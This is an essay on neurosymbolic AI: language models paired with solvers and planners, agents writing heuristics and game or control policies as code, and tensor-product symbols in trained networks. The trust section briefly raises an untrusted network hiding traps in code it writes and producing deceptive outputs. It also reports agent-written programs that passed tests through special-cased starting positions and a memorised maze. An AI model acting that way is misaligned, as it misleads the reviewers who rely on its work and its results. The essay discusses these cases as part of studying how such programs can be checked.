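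The pattern is similar for problems with longer chains of reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on writing logic proofs without a solver. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, fell below 40 per cent on the longest problems. Gemini 3.1 stayed nearly perfect, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 did somewhat worse. Solvers can handle some problems with millions of variables, so some problems will remain too large for an unaided model for a long time. But the size at which models typically fail keeps rising.

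Newer models are also much better at using solvers. Stefan Szeider's tutorial *Neurosymbolic AI: Solvers and LLMs* (2026) reports a test on 101 constraint problems described in English. The best system with a fixed sequence of steps solved about 70 per cent. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could run its formulas and revise them based on the results, solved all 101 in about 52 seconds each. In one problem, the numbers had 20 digits, too long for the solver, so the agent rewrote the sum column by column with carried digits. However, Szeider's group had first clarified 31 ambiguous descriptions and corrected 19 of the reference solutions, whereas people's real requests are often ambiguous and aren't clarified beforehand.

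Szeider's tutorial also shows that a solver can prove its answer is the best one, an advantage that better models do not remove. In its example, a user asks for the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals, starting in Vienna. The agent passes the problem to a solver, which finds a route of 1,564 km and proves that none of the other 20,000 or so is shorter. A language model might find the same route by itself, but it would have to rule out the others somehow to be sure it was the shortest.

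### Planning

Planning is a harder test for language models, because one illegal step ruins the whole plan. It is also a problem on which classical AI has worked since the 1960s. Planners still describe problems much as STRIPS did, in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Drew McDermott led its design for a competition in 1998, a decade after he gave up on writing down common sense in logic. A PDDL problem has two files. The domain file defines the possible relations and actions. A delivery company's might include this one:

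```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?truck ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?truck ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?truck ?to) (not (at ?truck ?from))))
```

A truck can drive from one place to another if it is at the first place and a road joins the two. Afterwards it is at the second place and no longer at the first. The task file lists the particular trucks, packages and cities, where everything starts, and the goal, such as having a certain package in London. The planner must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Ten trucks in twenty cities can be arranged in about 10¹³ ways, not counting the packages' locations.

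In 2023, Liu and colleagues applied the translate-then-solve idea to planning with a system called LLM+P. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how the language model translates an English request into PDDL and a classical planner, Fast Downward, finds the plan. A person still had to write the domain file. In Liu and colleagues' tests, LLM+P produced the best possible plan for most problems, while language models alone usually failed to produce even a workable one. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025), which tested twenty later models, found that some can also write missing actions for a domain file.

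### Heuristics written by language models

In LLM+P, the planner does all the planning. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) keeps the classical search but has language models write the heuristic that guides it. Planners normally use a heuristic that works in any domain. One of the most common, FF, estimates the distance to the goal as if actions never undid anything, so a truck that has driven from Paris to London also counts as still being in Paris. A heuristic designed for a single domain can be much better, but writing one takes an expert's time.

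For each domain, Corrêa and colleagues gave the language model the domain file, two sample tasks and example heuristics for two other domains, and collected 25 Python heuristics from it. They ran each heuristic on small training tasks and kept the one that solved the most. In Blocksworld, where the planner has to restack blocks one at a time, DeepSeek-R1's chosen heuristic adds one point for each misplaced block and two more for every block on top of it, so a misplaced block under three others adds seven points. The planner always continues from the arrangement with the lowest score.

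They then tested the heuristics on 720 larger tasks from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. A simple planner written in Python solved 373 of them with DeepSeek-R1's heuristics, 243 with FF and 120 with no heuristic. Fast Downward, which is written in C++ and runs much faster, solved 324 with the best of six general heuristics. The model fees for the whole study came to about $7. The benefit varied by domain. The Python planner solved 66 Blocksworld tasks with the new heuristic and 24 with FF, but in Floortile, where robots paint a pattern on a floor, it solved 4 with the new heuristic and 10 with FF.

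A bad heuristic makes the search slower but cannot produce an invalid plan, because the planner applies only legal actions. AlphaGeometry divides the work the same way. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applied heuristics written by a language model to planning problems that involve quantities, and in many cases the results matched those of the leading planners. Szeider describes language models that guess extra restrictions to shrink a solver's search. In one scheduling problem, golfers play in groups every week and no two may share a group more than once. A guess about the second week's groups led to solutions within three minutes for cases the solver had failed to solve in ten hours. A wrong guess can rule out every solution, so the original search runs alongside.

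In these experiments, the old search methods improved a great deal with machine-written knowledge, which is one kind of "revival". This was possible because anyone can measure whether a heuristic solves more tasks.

### Planning without a planner

Corrêa and colleagues had written that language models could not plan reliably by themselves, but their own tests overturned this within a year. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), later updated with newer models, used 45 newly generated tasks, some very large, in each of the same eight domains. Each language model received the PDDL files and had one attempt per task, without tools. A program called VAL checked the plans. The classical planners had up to 30 minutes per task on a single processor core.

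GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition, solved 234.

Familiar names might have helped the language models, since many descriptions of Blocksworld are online. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) showed how much names can matter by changing "pick-up" to "attack", "stack" to "overcome" and "on table" to "planet". A model trained on the ordinary version solved none of the renamed tasks and kept going back to the original actions. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, which never uses the meaning of a name.

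Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name with a random string. The number of tasks solved fell from 205 to 152 for GPT-5 and from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek-R1, but only to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
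| Floortile: paint a floor | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: run a lift | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: collect samples on a planet | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes through a maze | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners, then tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total** | **234** | **205** | **245** | **231** |

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, even with random names, so it may have remembered strategies for them. It never recognised the other four domains, but it still solved 134 of their tasks with random names, compared with 141 before the renaming. Memory therefore explains little of the result. Gemini needed longer reasoning for the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of about 65,000 tokens (pieces of text).

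The two also have different strengths, which the totals don't show. Gemini's lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where a simple routine works for every task. In Spanner, the agent can walk only one way along a corridor, so it must pick up enough spanners as it passes them. This is obvious to anyone who understands the problem, but a general heuristic does not detect it. Scorpion Maidu is far ahead in Rovers and comfortably ahead in Miconic and Sokoban. Choosing the better of the two for each domain would solve at least 279 tasks, 34 more than Gemini alone. That choice requires knowing the results in advance, but an agent could run the planner first and try the task itself if the planner failed.

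Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, which allows a rough comparison between planning directly and writing heuristics for a planner. Planning by itself, DeepSeek-R1 solved 44 per cent of the tasks. The Python planner using DeepSeek-R1's heuristics solved 52 per cent of a different set in the same range of sizes. Reusing a heuristic also takes almost no compute, whereas DeepSeek-R1 has to reason through each new task from the beginning and needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. The classical planners used at most 8 gigabytes of ordinary memory and typically finished within seconds.

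Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, regardless of length. Some classical planners can also guarantee that a plan is the shortest possible, which no language model can do alone.

### Does using a tool count?

Belle and Marcus think hybrids are the most promising way forward, partly because language models may fail when the symbols in a familiar problem are renamed. This suggested to them that a solver separate from the model is unavoidable. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are evidence against this, since it solved only 6 per cent fewer tasks after the renaming. Their point about reliability has more support, since Gemini failed on 115 of the original 360 tasks and VAL, a symbolic program, was needed to establish which plans worked.

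Belle and Marcus also count the code interpreters that AI companies connect to chatbots as neurosymbolic, though they concede in a footnote that people dispute whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver. Garcez considers a language model part of a neurosymbolic system once it writes a program and something executes it. He doesn't think that taking in and producing symbols is enough, though it would be under Kautz's first type. Szeider likewise calls tool use "the neurosymbolic bridge".

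There is a good argument for a stricter definition of "neurosymbolic". A Python interpreter carries out the steps the model has written, so the model has already worked out how to solve the problem. A SAT solver does much of the work of finding a solution itself, using methods taken directly from classical AI. If running any program counts, then every language model with access to a computer is neurosymbolic, and the claim that AI needs symbols means little more than that AI benefits from using a computer.

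Even when a language model uses a symbolic solver, the model decides that the problem suits the solver, works out which conditions matter, writes them down and judges whether the answer makes sense. Classical AI researchers tried to do these things with symbols too, and had the most trouble with them. On this view, a language model uses a planner as an accountant uses a calculator, and the planner's usefulness doesn't show that the classical theory of thinking was right.

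The two sides disagree less about what to build than about what to call the result. A delivery company might well use a language model to turn a manager's email into PDDL and a classical planner to reroute the trucks every few minutes on a cheap computer. That would be a success for classical planning, but not the one McCarthy had in mind, because he expected a program to understand the email by reasoning in logic.

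## Can AI coding agents write and maintain the rules that people could not?

DEC could afford to write XCON's rules but struggled to keep changing about half of them every year. If rule-based programs failed because they were too hard to maintain, coding agents may have removed the obstacle. An agent can change a rule, rerun every test and undo the change if something breaks, at any hour and for very little money. Jiayi Weng, a programmer who maintains a collection of simulated games and robots called EnvPool, makes this argument in *Learning Beyond Gradients* (May 2026). Weng thinks many heuristics were strong enough to be useful but too expensive to maintain, and compares maintaining expert systems by hand to spinning thread before the Industrial Revolution.

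Weng came across the idea by accident. EnvPool needed automatic players to check that its games behaved correctly, and running a neural network for every check took too much compute. So Weng had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write the players as ordinary programs, and they played much better than the checks required.

### How heuristic learning works

Programs usually learn such games by reinforcement learning. A neural network plays for a score, and training adjusts its weights to make actions that led to high scores more likely. In what Weng calls heuristic learning, the agent writes a program that plays the game, runs it, studies the failures, edits the code and runs it again. The agent also keeps a log of every attempt, including failed ideas, and a set of tests that show whether an edit has broken something that used to work.

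In Breakout, for example, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and the highest possible score is 864. Codex first worked out which actions moved the paddle left and right, and where the game's memory stored the positions of the ball and paddle. It then wrote a program that predicted where the ball would land and moved the paddle there. An early version scored 387. The program kept returning the ball, but in a loop that hit no new bricks. Codex found the loop by looking at a video and the last few dozen steps, and added a rule to aim off-centre when no brick had broken for a long time. That raised the score to 507. The next video showed the paddle overshooting when the ball was low and fast, and Codex corrected this, which raised the score to 839. Finally, Codex noticed that the off-centre rule was spoiling the end of the game, so it made the rule fade out as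 the ball came close to the paddle, and the program scored 864.

Codex then replaced the code that read the game's memory with code that finds the ball, paddle and bricks in the picture by their colour. This version reached a score of 864 after about 14,500 steps of play. Weng warns against describing this as learning the game from pictures in 14,500 steps, because Codex had already worked out the strategy.

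EURISKO's heuristics could raise their own scores, but Breakout keeps score independently of the program Codex was editing, so Codex always had a reliable measure of whether an edit had helped.

### Robots and Atari games

Ant is a simulated robot with four legs and eight joints, and it scores points mainly for moving forward. Codex started with a rhythm in which the left and right legs swing in opposite phase, which scored about 2,300. Adjusting the rhythm and steering raised the score to about 3,200, but more tuning didn't help. Codex then added planning. Before each movement, the program tries dozens of small variations on the next few movements in a copy of the physics simulator, chooses the best sequence, and makes only its first movement. This version averaged about 6,000, which Weng puts in the usual range for neural networks. The improvement came from search, the oldest classical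 technique, but it relied on an exact simulator of the robot's body, which nobody has for a real robot.

Weng also had Codex write a program to play VizDoom, a first-person shooting game. The program identifies enemies and supplies by colour and averaged 557 points over ten games, but Weng gives no other player's score for comparison.

The broadest test covered 57 Atari games. Codex worked on each game six times without human help, three times with access to the game's memory and three times with only the screen. On the scale used, random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. After a million steps of play, Codex's screen-only programs had a median score of 0.32, well ahead of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method from 2017. After nearly ten million steps they had reached 0.81, slightly behind two versions of PPO at 0.88 and 0.92. Results varied widely by game. The programs did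 relatively well at Tennis and Bowling, while PPO was much stronger at Atlantis and Video Pinball.

PPO is also a modest baseline. DeepMind's MuZero reached a median of about 20 on the same scale in 2019, using roughly a thousand times as much gameplay.

Weng's comparison counts steps in the game but not the computing that Codex used to read logs, write code and watch videos. Steps in an Atari game take very little computing, so saving them is not worth much in itself. Using fewer steps would matter in tasks where each trial is slow, expensive or dangerous.

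### Weng's limits, and the untested claim

One of the failures was Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player has to find keys and cross rooms full of traps. One run scored 400 points, about a twelfth of the human tester's score, by replaying a fixed sequence of 86 moves without reacting to the screen. Weng concluded that such games need programs with memory, search and ways to recover from mistakes, not just if-then rules. Weng also cannot imagine an agent writing a program that can classify photographs without a neural network on ImageNet, the collection on which neural networks made their breakthrough in 2012.

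Weng adds that a rule base that only grows turns into a "big ball of mud" that even the agent can't maintain, so the agent has to keep merging old patches into simpler rules. How much it can handle depends more on how much the rules affect one another than on how many there are. XCON's maintainers had the same problem.

Weng argues that agents can maintain rules over the long term but does not test it. The game Breakout has not changed since the 1970s, whereas XCON's rules had to keep changing because DEC kept changing its products. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) sets up a longer test, a game competition in which an agent revises its program between matches. But its main evaluation uses a fixed pool of opponents, so it would not show how well an agent adapts to years of change in the world.

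### Text games and flowing liquids

Other teams have since tested programs of this kind, often called *policies written as code*, against stronger opponents and on more useful tasks. In a chess contest, 78 per cent of the losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, came from illegal moves. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the model write a program that checks whether a move is legal, correct the program after each error, and use it to screen its own moves. After an average of about 15 rounds of correction, the checkers allowed no illegal moves in tests on 145 text games. With its checker, Flash beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 two-player games.

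Flash then wrote programs that play the whole game, so no language model is needed during play. On 16 one-player games, these programs earned an average reward of 0.870, against 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. This small lead came from large margins in a few games, since GPT-5.2 did better in five games, the programs did better in three, and the other eight were ties. The programs' advantage in cost is clearer. They cost almost nothing to run once finished, while testing GPT-5.2 with and without extended reasoning cost about $640.

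Lou and colleagues did not try this with two-player games, which they considered much harder. A good player has to anticipate an opponent, usually by searching ahead during play. To search ahead, the agent would have to write an accurate simulation of the game as well as a strategy.

Simulating a flowing liquid takes far more computing than running an Atari game, so needing fewer trials is an advantage there. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) compared agent-written control programs with neural networks on 13 such tasks. Both had the same simulation budget, and the agents could not look inside the simulator or train their own networks. The programs beat the best network on eight tasks, matched it on two and lost on three. In one turbulent channel, they cut drag by almost 40 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for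 the best network. The agent cost about $12 per task.

One of these programs controls a thin film of liquid that forms waves as it runs down a surface. Five small jets have to flatten the waves, but the sensors are upstream of them. For each jet, the program:

1. summarises the passing wave by its average, slope, curvature and latest value;
2. waits eleven time steps, roughly the time the wave takes to arrive;
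3. pushes against the wave, with a strength of about 0.35 times the summary, and ignores very small corrections;
4. smooths the result, so that each new setting is 16 per cent new and 84 per cent the previous one.

An engineer can read this program and see why it works. When Garnier and colleagues doubled the number of jets to ten, the agent kept the program's structure and changed only a few numbers, such as the delay, which fell from eleven steps to eight. The adapted program eventually beat the best network on that version too.

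### Agents as designers of algorithms

Agents can also write the heuristics inside larger programs, as they did for classical planners. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, does this by evolutionary search, in which language models propose edits and an automatic test scores each version. One result was a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Roughly, it favours machines on which the job would use equal shares of the free memory and free processor time, so that neither runs out while the other is left unused. According to Google, the rule recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity, and engineers chose it over a neural network partly because they could read and debug it.

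Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, tested four coding agents on harder scheduling and routing problems. The agents had to improve good solvers written by experts in some tasks and start from scratch in others. The final tests used problems the agents had not seen. The table gives the best agent's result on four of the five problems, and lower is better.

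| Problem | Experts' solver | Best agent, improving it | Best agent, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering jobs through a row of machines (time above best known) | 2.05% | 0.45% | −0.46% |
| Shortest tour of 21,000 to 48,000 cities (length above best known) | 2.24% | 0.014% | 0.40% |
| Cutting glass sheets (glass wasted) | 5.3% | 5.2% | 18.7% |
| Loading trucks (cost above best contest result) | 0.42% | −0.29% | 21.7% |

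On the job-ordering problem, programs that agents wrote from scratch often beat the best solutions on record, and they also did better than programs that agents built from the experts' code. Starting from that code may have held the agents back, as imitating human games held back DeepMind's Go program, although the agents did not get exactly the same amount of testing in each case. On the fifth problem, scheduling repairs to the French power grid, two of three agents that started from scratch beat the experts' solver on the cases that all the programs could handle.

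The agents trailed badly elsewhere. Without the experts' code, the best of them wasted more than three times as much glass. Lv and colleagues also found that changing only the population size in the original touring solver, from 300 to 100, brought it to 0.014 per cent as well. The agents had made many changes and done no better. So in late 2026 agents could improve almost any solver that experts had already built, but they could not reliably replace decades of work on a hard problem.

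### Where does the knowledge come from?

A coding agent contains a neural network trained on much of what people have written about games, robots and algorithms. The symbolic programs it writes may therefore only record what people had already worked out, as a textbook does.

In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) tried to measure how much the network contributes. They had ten language models each improve simple starting programs for 27 control tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the starting programs averaged 0.204, PPO 0.656, and the best model's programs 0.728. Five of the ten models did better than PPO, and the weakest reached 0.443. Every model had the same tasks and starting programs, so the differences came mostly from the models.

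In the next test, GLM-5.3 always ran the experiments, while the model proposing the programs varied. The average score was 0.718 when GLM-5.3 also made the proposals and 0.646 when a weak model did. The same weak model had scored 0.443 doing both jobs. Better proposals helped, but better experimenting helped the weak model more, and both skills belong to the neural network.

Zheng and colleagues also found that in a typical successful run, the first improvement accounted for about 90 per cent of the total gain. They take this as a sign that the model is writing down an answer it already has rather than learning step by step. That is plausible, but the starting programs were poor, so almost any method would have made its largest gain first.

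Memory of particular games explains only part of the success. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill had Gemini 3 Pro write programs for 19 tasks, and the programs matched or beat the best reinforcement-learning method on 15. On one task the model had reproduced a maze from its public documentation, so the researchers changed the maze. They also randomly generated new grid worlds, which the model could not have seen, and its programs still did as well as reinforcement learning. The model drew on general knowledge of how people solve such problems: its programs estimated from experience how moves worked and then ran standard planning methods, such as Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm from the 1950s. Its programs did worse than reinforcement learning on the robots they had to control joint by joint.

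Agents can sometimes get the knowledge they need from the task itself. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) let agents read the source code of the games they would play. The resulting programs matched or beat reinforcement learning with much less practice, and some worked without any. But a game's source code contains all of its rules, and a factory or a hospital has no equivalent.

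Training on the same text may even help models write programs that work together. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), agents in separate sessions wrote programs for a cooperative game without seeing one another's work, and the programs scored higher as partners than earlier methods did in all three versions of the game. Programs cooperate more easily if they follow the same conventions, and the models may have learned the same ones from their training text.

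Cyc's staff under Lenat had to get knowledge from people, while the new method gets it from a neural network that has already learned it. The method works so well in games and simulators because they make it easy to test each new rule. Cyc's staff had no easy way to test rules about everyday knowledge.

### Would a million AI researchers make GOFAI rational?

Dwarkesh Patel took the labour argument further in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview. On his reading of the bitter lesson, human tinkering works, but the supply of human researchers grows far more slowly than computing power. Once AI systems can do research, their number can grow as fast as the computers that run them. With millions of such researchers, he suggested, it might become rational to have them do good old-fashioned AI.

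Sutton doubted that the question made sense. If general methods had already produced AI with human-level abilities, he answered, "Then we're done." If those systems were not yet superhuman, the knowledge they wrote down would not be superhuman either. Patel replied that there are degrees of superhuman ability, since AlphaZero would beat AlphaGo every time. Sutton pointed out that AlphaZero had improved by giving up human knowledge and learning from experience, so he found it odd to propose adding another agent's expertise. But when Patel pressed him, Sutton called the bitter lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

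His second answer is too strong, because a program can be better than its author. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.673 when it played the 16 text games itself, while the programs it wrote averaged 0.870. It could test each program, keep what worked and try again without being a good player. The result still partly supports Sutton, because the gain came from experience, as he recommends, and the rules only recorded what was learned.

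His point about AlphaZero is harder to answer, because the compute used to run the AI researchers could train a network instead. In the Atari tests, written programs did better when there was little experience to learn from, but networks far surpassed them when there was a lot. Patel's researchers would probably write rules for some problems and train networks for many others.

### Counting palm trees

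Vision is the clearest case where rules look hopeless. A 4K photograph has 8.3 million pixels with three colour values each, or about 25 million numbers. Nobody can write a function that takes those numbers and counts the palm trees in the picture. Palms can be tall or short, half hidden, out of focus or painted on a wall. The objection is that a function handling all this would need so many small numerical adjustments that it would be as unreadable as a neural network. A million tireless programmers could perhaps write it, but they would have spent enormous effort building what is in effect a neural network.

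Garnier and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem. In one task, where higher scores are better, a program that read a few sensors scored −0.124. When they let the agent use measurements from the whole flow, which contain far more information, its best program scored −0.333. The best network scored almost 0. The agent had more measurements to search through but no indication of which ones mattered.

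Weng's VizDoom player avoids the difficulty because a few colours are enough to identify the enemies. At least one programmer has gone further by having coding agents build a purely symbolic image classifier for ImageNet-10, which has ten categories instead of ImageNet's thousand. Even a good result there would be weak evidence about the full ImageNet, because with only ten categories, a crude cue such as blue water behind a ship can separate many of the pictures.

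Defenders of agent-written rules answer that many problems, unlike recognizing palm trees, come with very little data. Someone predicting the positions of the planets could train a network on 10,000 observations, but would do much better to write down Newton's laws and fit a few numbers. Data is also scarce for a robot learning a new job, since every attempt takes time and may break something. The flow-control results and the early stages of the Atari tests support this reply. But Newton's laws are short and work because gravity is simple. No short law describes palm trees, so a shortage of photographs would not make the rules easier to write.

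Weng proposes a hybrid system for robots in which small neural networks would handle perception, and written rules would handle safety limits, recovery from mistakes and quick adjustment to new conditions. A language model would revise the rules, and engineers would periodically train the networks on lessons learned from the rules. Even Weng, the strongest recent advocate of machine-written rules, does not expect them to work alone.

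### Programs that people can check

Another reason to want rules, apart from performance, is trust. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse proposed having an untrusted neural network write a program that people can trust. Some answers, such as mathematical proofs, can be checked without trusting their source. But only a strong player can verify that a chess move is best, and most business or medical advice also takes expertise to check. For such problems, people have to trust whatever produced the answer.

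Engineers can try to understand the network's internal workings or rely on how they trained it, but both are difficult. Skalse suggested having the network write a readable program, checking the program, and then using it in place of the network. For example, a language model might write a medical expert system. Doctors could inspect its rules and establish that no input leads it to recommend homeopathy. They could not be sure of that with a chatbot, even after trying thousands of questions.

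Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, objected that writing a readable program with general intelligence is probably at least as hard as building general intelligence, and perhaps much harder. Every example of intelligent behaviour so far comes from brains or large neural networks. Intelligence may consist of a vast number of messy details that people could follow only in outline. Models would also have few examples to learn from, because nobody has ever written such a program.

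Skalse accepted most of this. He wanted to make a powerful system trustworthy, and did not claim that the method would avoid the need to build one. He conceded that the network would at least have to be willing to write code without hidden traps that reviewers could miss. He thought this would be easier to achieve than a network people could trust with everything, because writing a program is a limited task. A fleet of AI programmers could put a thousand years of labour into an expert system over a weekend.

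He also argued that if no readable program can do a job, then attempts to understand a network that does it must also fail, because a full explanation of the network would amount to such a program. This applies only to complete explanations. Researchers might, for instance, learn enough about a network to detect deceptive outputs without being able to rewrite the network as rules.

Small experiments since then give the proposal some support. An early version of Weng's VizDoom player contained special cases for particular starting positions, and Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill's model had copied a maze. People could find and remove both tricks because they were visible in the code, whereas in a neural network they would have been spread across the weights. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. Its 59 lines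 include rules such as firing the main engine if the craft is high up and falling too fast. The program succeeded in 70 per cent of its landings and PPO in 60 per cent, but the program's average score was a third lower than PPO's. If each figure comes from ten landings, as the scores during development did, the program succeeded only once more than PPO.

A person can check 59 lines in an afternoon, but nobody can check a million rules that way, even if each one is clear, because rules interact. The numbers in a rule can also be hard to interpret. The program for the liquid film multiplies the slope of a wave by 0.5847514, and Garnier and colleagues advise against reading physical meaning into such figures. Skalse would accept a rule that works on average for reasons nobody knows, provided that people understand what the rule does. Understanding what rules do is enough to rule out homeopathy,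 but not to tell whether the remaining advice is good.

The likely compromise is a program that uses readable code wherever possible and a neural network for the rest. A chess program that combines classical search with a network for judging positions is easier to understand than a network that chooses moves directly. Agents could go further and write a thousand small functions that detect features such as a pair of bishops or a king sheltered by pawns. A much smaller network could then weigh these features, leaving people less network to interpret. It is unclear how much smaller the network could be without weakening the program. Stockfish's developers deleted its hand-written rules, which is discouraging, so people who want a readable program may have to accept a weaker one.

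## Do neural networks build symbols of their own?

A neural network may contain symbols even if nobody can read it as a program. If training produces symbols without anyone building them in, the classical researchers were partly right about what thinking requires, even though few of today's systems are built the way they proposed. This idea is older than language models and came out of an argument that neural networks could not explain human thought.

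### The argument from systematicity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), when neural networks were coming back into fashion. They started from the fact that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", and called this property of thought *systematicity*. A tourist can memorise from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but a native speaker who can say one can always say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that animal thought is systematic too, so that no animal could learn to pick out a square larger than a triangle but not a triangle larger than a square.

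A symbolic system explains this easily. If a mind represents the first thought by putting symbols for John and the girl into places for "lover" and "loved", it already has everything it needs for the second. A neural network might instead have one feature that means "John as lover" and another that means "the girl as loved". "John as loved" would then be a separate feature, as unrelated to "John as lover" as "has a handle" is. Training might produce all of these features or only some of them, and Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why human minds always have the full set.

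Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed with everyone else in the debate that a network could imitate an ordinary computer, including one that runs a symbolic program, and so could behave systematically. Their objection, as *Systematicity redux* sets it out, is a dilemma. If a network contains no structured symbols, it does not explain systematicity, and if it does contain them, it explains systematicity only by implementing a symbol system, so it is no alternative to the classical theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn compared the second case to geology, where scientists who model molecules do not claim to have done away with rocks and mountains.

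Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that network researchers had already proposed several ways to represent structure, so the two sides could not really be disagreeing about that. The dilemma also leaves out a middle case, a network that contains something close to a symbol system. Paul Smolensky, then at the University of Colorado, worked out what such a network might look like.

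### Symbols as lists of numbers

Networks store information as vectors, which are lists of numbers. The simplest way to combine two vectors is to add them, but addition ignores order. If John is (3, 1) and Mary is (1, 4), their sum is (4, 5) whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John.

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, developed a method he had first outlined in 1987 for representing symbolic structures in a neural network. Each position in a structure, which he called a *role*, has its own vector, as does each *filler*, the thing that occupies a position. To assign a filler to a role, the network multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives a table of products. It then adds the tables for all the filler-role pairs to get a *tensor product representation*.

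Suppose the lover role is (2, 1) and the loved role is (1, 1). For "John loves Mary":

- John as lover: 3 × 2, 3 × 1, 1 × 2, 1 × 1, which is (6, 3, 2, 1)
- Mary as loved: 1 × 1, 1 × 1, 4 × 1, 4 × 1, which is (1, 1, 4, 4)
- Total: (7, 4, 6, 5)

"Mary loves John" gives (2, 1, 8, 4) + (3, 3, 1, 1) = (5, 4, 9, 5), so the two sentences now have different vectors.

To find the lover, the network needs another vector that picks out the lover role and cancels the loved role. The vector (1, −1) does this. Multiplying it by the lover role, number by number, and adding the results gives 2 − 1 = 1, while the loved role gives 1 − 1 = 0. Doing the same with each half of (7, 4, 6, 5) gives 7 − 4 = 3 and 6 − 5 = 1. The answer is (3, 1), the vector for John. The vector (−1, 2) recovers Mary in the same way.

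John isn't obvious from the numbers (7, 4, 6, 5), because each of them depends on both people. But recovering him takes only multiplication and addition, which a network's units already do.

Smolensky proved that the recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. With only two numbers per role, that allows two roles. If the sentence also had a witness, each person recovered would be partly mixed with the others. Longer vectors allow more roles, and a network with too many roles loses accuracy gradually.

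This scheme avoids the problem of "John as lover" and "John as loved" being unrelated, because both use the same vector for John. A network that has the four vectors can form either sentence. But Smolensky designed the scheme by hand, and he did not think the networks of 1990 were powerful enough to learn it themselves. He also did not want networks that merely imitated symbolic programs, because he expected them to be "just as brittle" as the originals. He hoped that a network could use symbolic structure while processing it more flexibly.

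### Looking inside trained networks

By 2026, networks were powerful enough for researchers to check whether they had learned the tensor-product scheme. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested ordinary networks not designed to use tensor products.

They began with small networks trained to reverse lists of up to six letters. The first half of each network turns the list into a single vector, and the second half writes out the reversed list from that vector. The researchers guessed what the roles might be, then fitted a tensor product equation to the vectors. They could adjust only the vectors for letters and roles, and a final step that stretches, rotates and shifts the result. Then they replaced the first half of the network with the equation.

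When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, the second half of the network still wrote the right answer at least 99.98 per cent of the time in all ten trained networks. When the roles gave only the position from the left, it did badly. Roles based on neighbouring letters also did worse, although there were 729 of them and only 21 roles for position from both ends, so the success did not come just from having more numbers to adjust. In networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original order is irrelevant, an equation with no positions worked well. The networks seem to represent structure when the task requires it.

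The main experiment used GPT-OSS-20b, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published. It covered four domains that researchers have long treated as symbolic:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- logic, in the form of syllogisms with four possible conclusions
- computer code, where the model predicts what a short Python program returns
- language, where the model makes a sentence passive, changes its tense or turns it into a question

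GPT-OSS computes a vector for every piece of the input at each of its 25 layers. McCoy and colleagues replaced these vectors with ones from their equations, left the vectors for the instructions alone, and let the model write its answer. With the best choice of roles, accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below the model's own on any of the six tasks, with the largest drop in arithmetic. These roles make the vector for each word also record the words before it. The vector for "poet" in "the spy helped the poet", for example, records that "spy" was the subject.

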